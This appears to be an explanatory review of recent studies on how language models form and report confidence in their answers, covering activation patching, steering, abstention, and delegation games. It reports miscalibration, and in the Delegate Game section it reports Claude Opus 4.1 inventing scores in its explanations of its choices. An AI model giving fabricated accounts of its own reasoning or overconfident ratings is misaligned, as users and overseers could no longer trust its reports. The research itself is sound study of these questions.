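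If the damage lowers the rating from 0.85 to 0.05 and the restoration raises it to 0.25, recovery is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25, while restoring the next token recovered none.

The activations at the line break might still represent the answer rather than confidence in it. To test this, the researchers copied them from one question to another. Suppose Gemma rates "Canberra" as "Almost certain" and its answer about an obscure footballer's birthplace as "Really unlikely". If the line break carries confidence, copying its activations from the footballer question to the Australia question should lower the rating of "Canberra", even though the text hasn't changed. Swaps of this kind did lower high ratings, and the reverse swaps raised low ones. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect, so the shift was not just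 the result of inserting activations from another question.

Finally, the researchers blocked the connections that let one token draw on another. Blocking the final token, a colon, from drawing on the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. With a shorter prompt, blocking its connection to the line break changed about 21%. The final token therefore seems to retrieve confidence the model has already formed rather than compute it afresh.

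That confidence also forms in places other than the line break. In the longer prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could draw on the answer, and 40% still changed when only the line break could. Some of the hundred or more tokens in the instructions, which come after the request has begun, probably draw on the answer too. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one. Their figures show more clearly that it is substantial than that it is dominant.

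It is also uncertain whether a model forms this confidence every time it answers a question. The experiments show that the confidence forms before the explicit request for it, but the prompt began by introducing a question and an answer that the model had given before. That introduction, which ordinary conversations lack, might suggest that a judgement is coming.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and general exam questions, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, erasing the information at the line break did not change the ratings, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information, especially towards its end.

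### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's confidence ratings are a readout of token probability. They tried to predict the ratings from six summaries of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

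Steering the activations just before the answer supports the same conclusion. Those activations directly determine the probabilities for the answer's first token, but changing them had no effect on the later rating. Gemma's ratings therefore reflect more than how probable its words were.

Average token probability was slightly better than the model's confidence ratings at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. Cacioli also notes that the spread of a model's token probabilities in a single run separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does.

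A broader version of the readout account is also still possible, in which the rating is a readout of how probable the answer's meaning is across all its wordings. Token probability applies to only one wording, and none of the six summaries measures the probability of the meaning. Comparing the ratings with semantic entropy would help to test this version.

### Fit and familiarity

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But an answer can fit because the model has usable knowledge, or because the question and answer often appear together in text. "Canberra" fits a question about Australia's capital either way. In the car-wash puzzle, "walk" is wrong but fits a distance of 50 metres very well. A model that checks its answer using the same associations that produced it will accept the wrong answer.

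The main experiments used trivia questions, where association and knowledge are especially hard to separate. The damaged answers don't help separate them, because an average of 100 answers isn't a plausible wrong answer. Gemma could have given them low ratings just because they made no sense.

A more direct test would start with correct answers that Gemma rates equally highly, then change the questions and group the original answers by whether Gemma still answers correctly. If a classifier could distinguish the two groups using the activations at the line break, with questions matched on difficulty, the activations would contain information about how Gemma reached its answers that its ratings don't reflect.

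A model's rating of one internal state can follow a different state more closely. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models, including Gemma 3 27B, rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity during conversations, then compared each rating with measures of all four states computed from the model's activations. The rating followed the measure of its own state most closely in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A confidence rating might similarly follow familiarity, or how common the topic is, as closely as it follows the quality of the answer, so this needs checking.

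These ratings also differed from Gemma's confidence in their timing. In the combinations where a rating rose reliably with the measure of the state being rated, that measure explained on average 2.0% of the variation in ratings when taken before the request for a rating and 13.6% when taken after it. The request shifted the measured state, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the previous reply. Evidence that confidence exists before the request therefore can't be generalized to all self-ratings.

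### Components that raise the ratings of wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied why models give high confidence ratings to wrong answers. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which first answered a question and then rated the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have answered correctly. For example, if the model had said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they replaced "Sydney" with "Canberra" and changed nothing else.

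To measure the effect before the model wrote a number, they compared its scores for the first tokens of high and low ratings:

confidence signal = average score for six ratings from 70 to 99 − average score for six ratings from 0 to 30

Inserting the truth raised this signal for some questions, lowered it for others and left the rest almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause by studying the questions where the signal fell sharply, meaning that the model had been much more confident in its mistake than in the truth.

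The signal comes from a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, 3,000 of the 527,743 connections between components were enough to reproduce most of the signal, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of it. Many of the same components appeared on all three question sets, so the inflated confidence isn't tied to one kind of question.

Replacing the activations of the ten most important components with an average greatly improved Llama's calibration on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But some of this improvement may come from flatter ratings. A model that is right 20% of the time and rates every answer at 20 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, so if Llama's accuracy is near 20%, the change may have made it uniformly unsure. A gentler intervention gave a worse ECE (0.063) but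 a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that it preserved more of the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers, which AUROC would measure directly.

A model that is more confident in a mistake than in the correct answer may still be evaluating its answers. If it judges them by familiarity, it can rate a common error above a correct answer that rarely appeared in its training text. Kumaran and colleagues also cite evidence that choosing an answer inflates a model's confidence in it, as happens in people.

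### Solving and rating at the same time

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have good information about their accuracy but don't use it in their ratings. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly base versions not yet trained to follow instructions. They prompted the models in three ways, requesting only an answer, only the chance of answering correctly, or both.

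Miao and Ungar looked for two directions in the models' activations, one that predicts accuracy and one that predicts the confidence rating. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04, so the directions were almost at right angles. They conclude that the models represent accuracy and stated confidence separately.

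Two directions at right angles can represent related quantities. The axes on a chart of people's height and weight are at right angles, but taller people still tend to weigh more. Finding out whether ratings follow accuracy requires comparing the ratings with whether the answers are correct, for example using AUROC.

The accuracy signal also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because Miao and Ungar read it at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced an answer. The classifier that Xia and colleagues trained on the question alone has the same limitation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts, so it is a good estimate of how hard the question is for that model.

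Miao and Ungar calculated a confidence direction by subtracting Qwen's average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, and calculated an accuracy direction in the same way. When Qwen only rated its chances of solving a problem, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine was negative in every layer and fell as low as −0.63, though in a different layer from the +0.26. Activations for high confidence then resembled those for wrong answers, which Miao and Ungar call "reasoning contamination".

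Steering Mistral-7B along the confidence direction moved its average rating of its chances on maths problems from 23% to 99%, when it was rating them without attempting to solve them. Steering confidence while a model was also solving the problem reduced its accuracy, so the researchers had it rate its confidence in a separate run. They then steered that rating towards the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

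### Whether the three studies conflict

The studies mostly describe different settings.

| Models | What the model rates | Where researchers measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | A finished answer | After the answer and at the end of the request | Confidence forms before the request |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | A finished answer | At the end of the request | A few components raise ratings of mistakes |
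| Basic models with 7–8 billion parameters | Its chance of being right, with or without answering | Before the answer | Confidence and accuracy directions differ |

The first two results are compatible, because a model could form an evaluation just after its answer, and later components could raise the rating as the model retrieves that evaluation. Zhao and colleagues intervened at the end of the request, where Gemma retrieves its confidence. Nobody has yet traced both steps in one model, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

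The third study is harder to compare because the researchers took their measurements when there was no finished answer to evaluate. Its result for rating alone, a weak positive alignment, is compatible with Gemma's AUROC of 0.71. Its result for solving and rating together doesn't seem to hold for Gemma. Gemma first gave its answers and confidence ratings in the same reply, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the ones it gave later in a separate request. If answering and rating together had reversed its confidence, the correlation should have been negative. But Gemma didn't write out any reasoning, and writing it out may be what causes the reversal.

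The studies disagree about how good the evaluation is. Kumaran and colleagues call it "sophisticated", while Miao and Ungar describe ratings as largely detached from accuracy. An AUROC of 0.71 lies between these descriptions. It is safer to ask for ratings in a separate step after the answer.

### Declining to answer when unsure

Confidence can also show in what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, then got the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The second prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one.

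| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the option | 637 | 363 | – |
| With the option | 300 | 134 | 566 |

GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its token probability had been low the first time. Token probability had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or subject matter. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

Abstaining raised the model's accuracy on the questions it answered only a little, from 63.7% to 69.1%. The model gave up about three right answers for every two wrong ones it avoided, compared with about three and a half if it had abstained at random. Confidence was the best predictor of abstention that the study tested, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

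The study also steered Gemma 3 27B, and abstentions fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers built the steering direction from cases where Gemma preferred an answer to abstaining by a wide or a narrow margin. Adding a direction that represents a preference for answering should reduce abstentions almost by definition, whether or not that preference comes from confidence.

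The results for stated confidence avoid this problem. The researchers asked four models, in a separate request, to rate their confidence in their first answers. In all four, the rating helped predict whether the model would later abstain, even after accounting for token probability and difficulty. The rating was worse than token probability at identifying mistakes, however. Ratings therefore add information about a model's behaviour, but that information isn't necessarily accurate.

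Models can also adjust to risk. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium choose between two options, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Some prompts included a warning that wrongly choosing one of the options carried a high risk. All three models then chose that option less readily, without being asked how confident they were. Switching answers at random would also reduce the use of the risky option, so this result alone doesn't show that the models changed the answers they were least sure of. However, random switching would lower d′, which measures how well a model tells the two options apart.

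### Answering or delegating

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted a method from research on animals, which can't rate their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the paper's Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize the team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. Beforehand, the model sees 50 other questions with feedback on the teammate's answers.

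Suppose a model and its teammate would each get 50 of 100 questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team gets about 50. If it can tell exactly which questions it will get right, it keeps those 50 and delegates the rest. The teammate might get half of those right, which would bring the team to 75. The model never has to state its confidence, so copying the way people express certainty doesn't raise the team's score.

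Ackerman tested 17 models on difficult science questions and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The models had already answered the questions, so Ackerman could check whether they delegated the ones they had got wrong.

A model could also play well by delegating questions that look hard. To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's subject, length, answer type and share of non-letter characters, along with human difficulty ratings where they existed. For models that reveal token probabilities, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly. Ackerman then calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing what these controls can predict.

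Many models passed this test, but not by much. The highest partial correlation between delegating and having been wrong earlier was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The highest partial correlation between delegating and the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, although few did well on all four sets of questions.

A question's surface features often influenced delegation as much as the model's own uncertainty did, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. Some hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate who had answered everything correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than its stronger member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual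 ones.

When Claude Opus 4.1 was allowed to explain its choices, its explanations included made-up scores for the 50 earlier questions, with 11 correct in one reply, 32 in another and 18 in a third. These explanations look like imitated text, so they are a poor guide to why the model delegated.

Ackerman also asked models how confident they were that they would get each question right. In most cases, these ratings followed the surface features more closely and the entropy less closely than the delegation choices did. A model's behavior may therefore be a better measure of its uncertainty than its reported confidence, at least when it gives the rating before answering.

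A model might start answering when it should be deciding whether to delegate, so a strong pull towards one option could stop it from delegating. Ackerman therefore had some models first choose only between answering and delegating, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The relationship with entropy weakened but did not disappear. In a conference poster on the same study, Ackerman (2026) accepts that some surface cues may remain and that models may have learned in training which kinds of question they get wrong.

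The game doesn't distinguish understanding from pattern-matching, because a memorised answer has low entropy and is usually right, so a good player should answer the question itself rather than delegate it. A researcher could adapt the game by telling the model that the team will be scored on a changed version of each question, which the model hasn't seen yet. A model that can identify its memorised answers should then delegate more of those questions.

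A second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier test again, but not its earlier answer. The prompt tells it that the answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and asks for a different one. Some answers would change anyway, so Ackerman compared the results with a neutral prompt, which told the model that its earlier response had been lost:

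score = (share changed in the game − share changed with the neutral prompt) / (1 − share changed with the neutral prompt)

If a model changes 20% of its answers with the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, it scores 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. The best models scored about half of what they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that could not be explained by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic.

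All the models were more likely to change an answer if they had been uncertain about it the first time. After being told that they were wrong, they most often repeated the answers they had been most certain about. A model might do this because it has firmly memorised an answer, which the same question keeps bringing back. But the feedback was sometimes false, and a model might also repeat an answer because it has good reasons for it.
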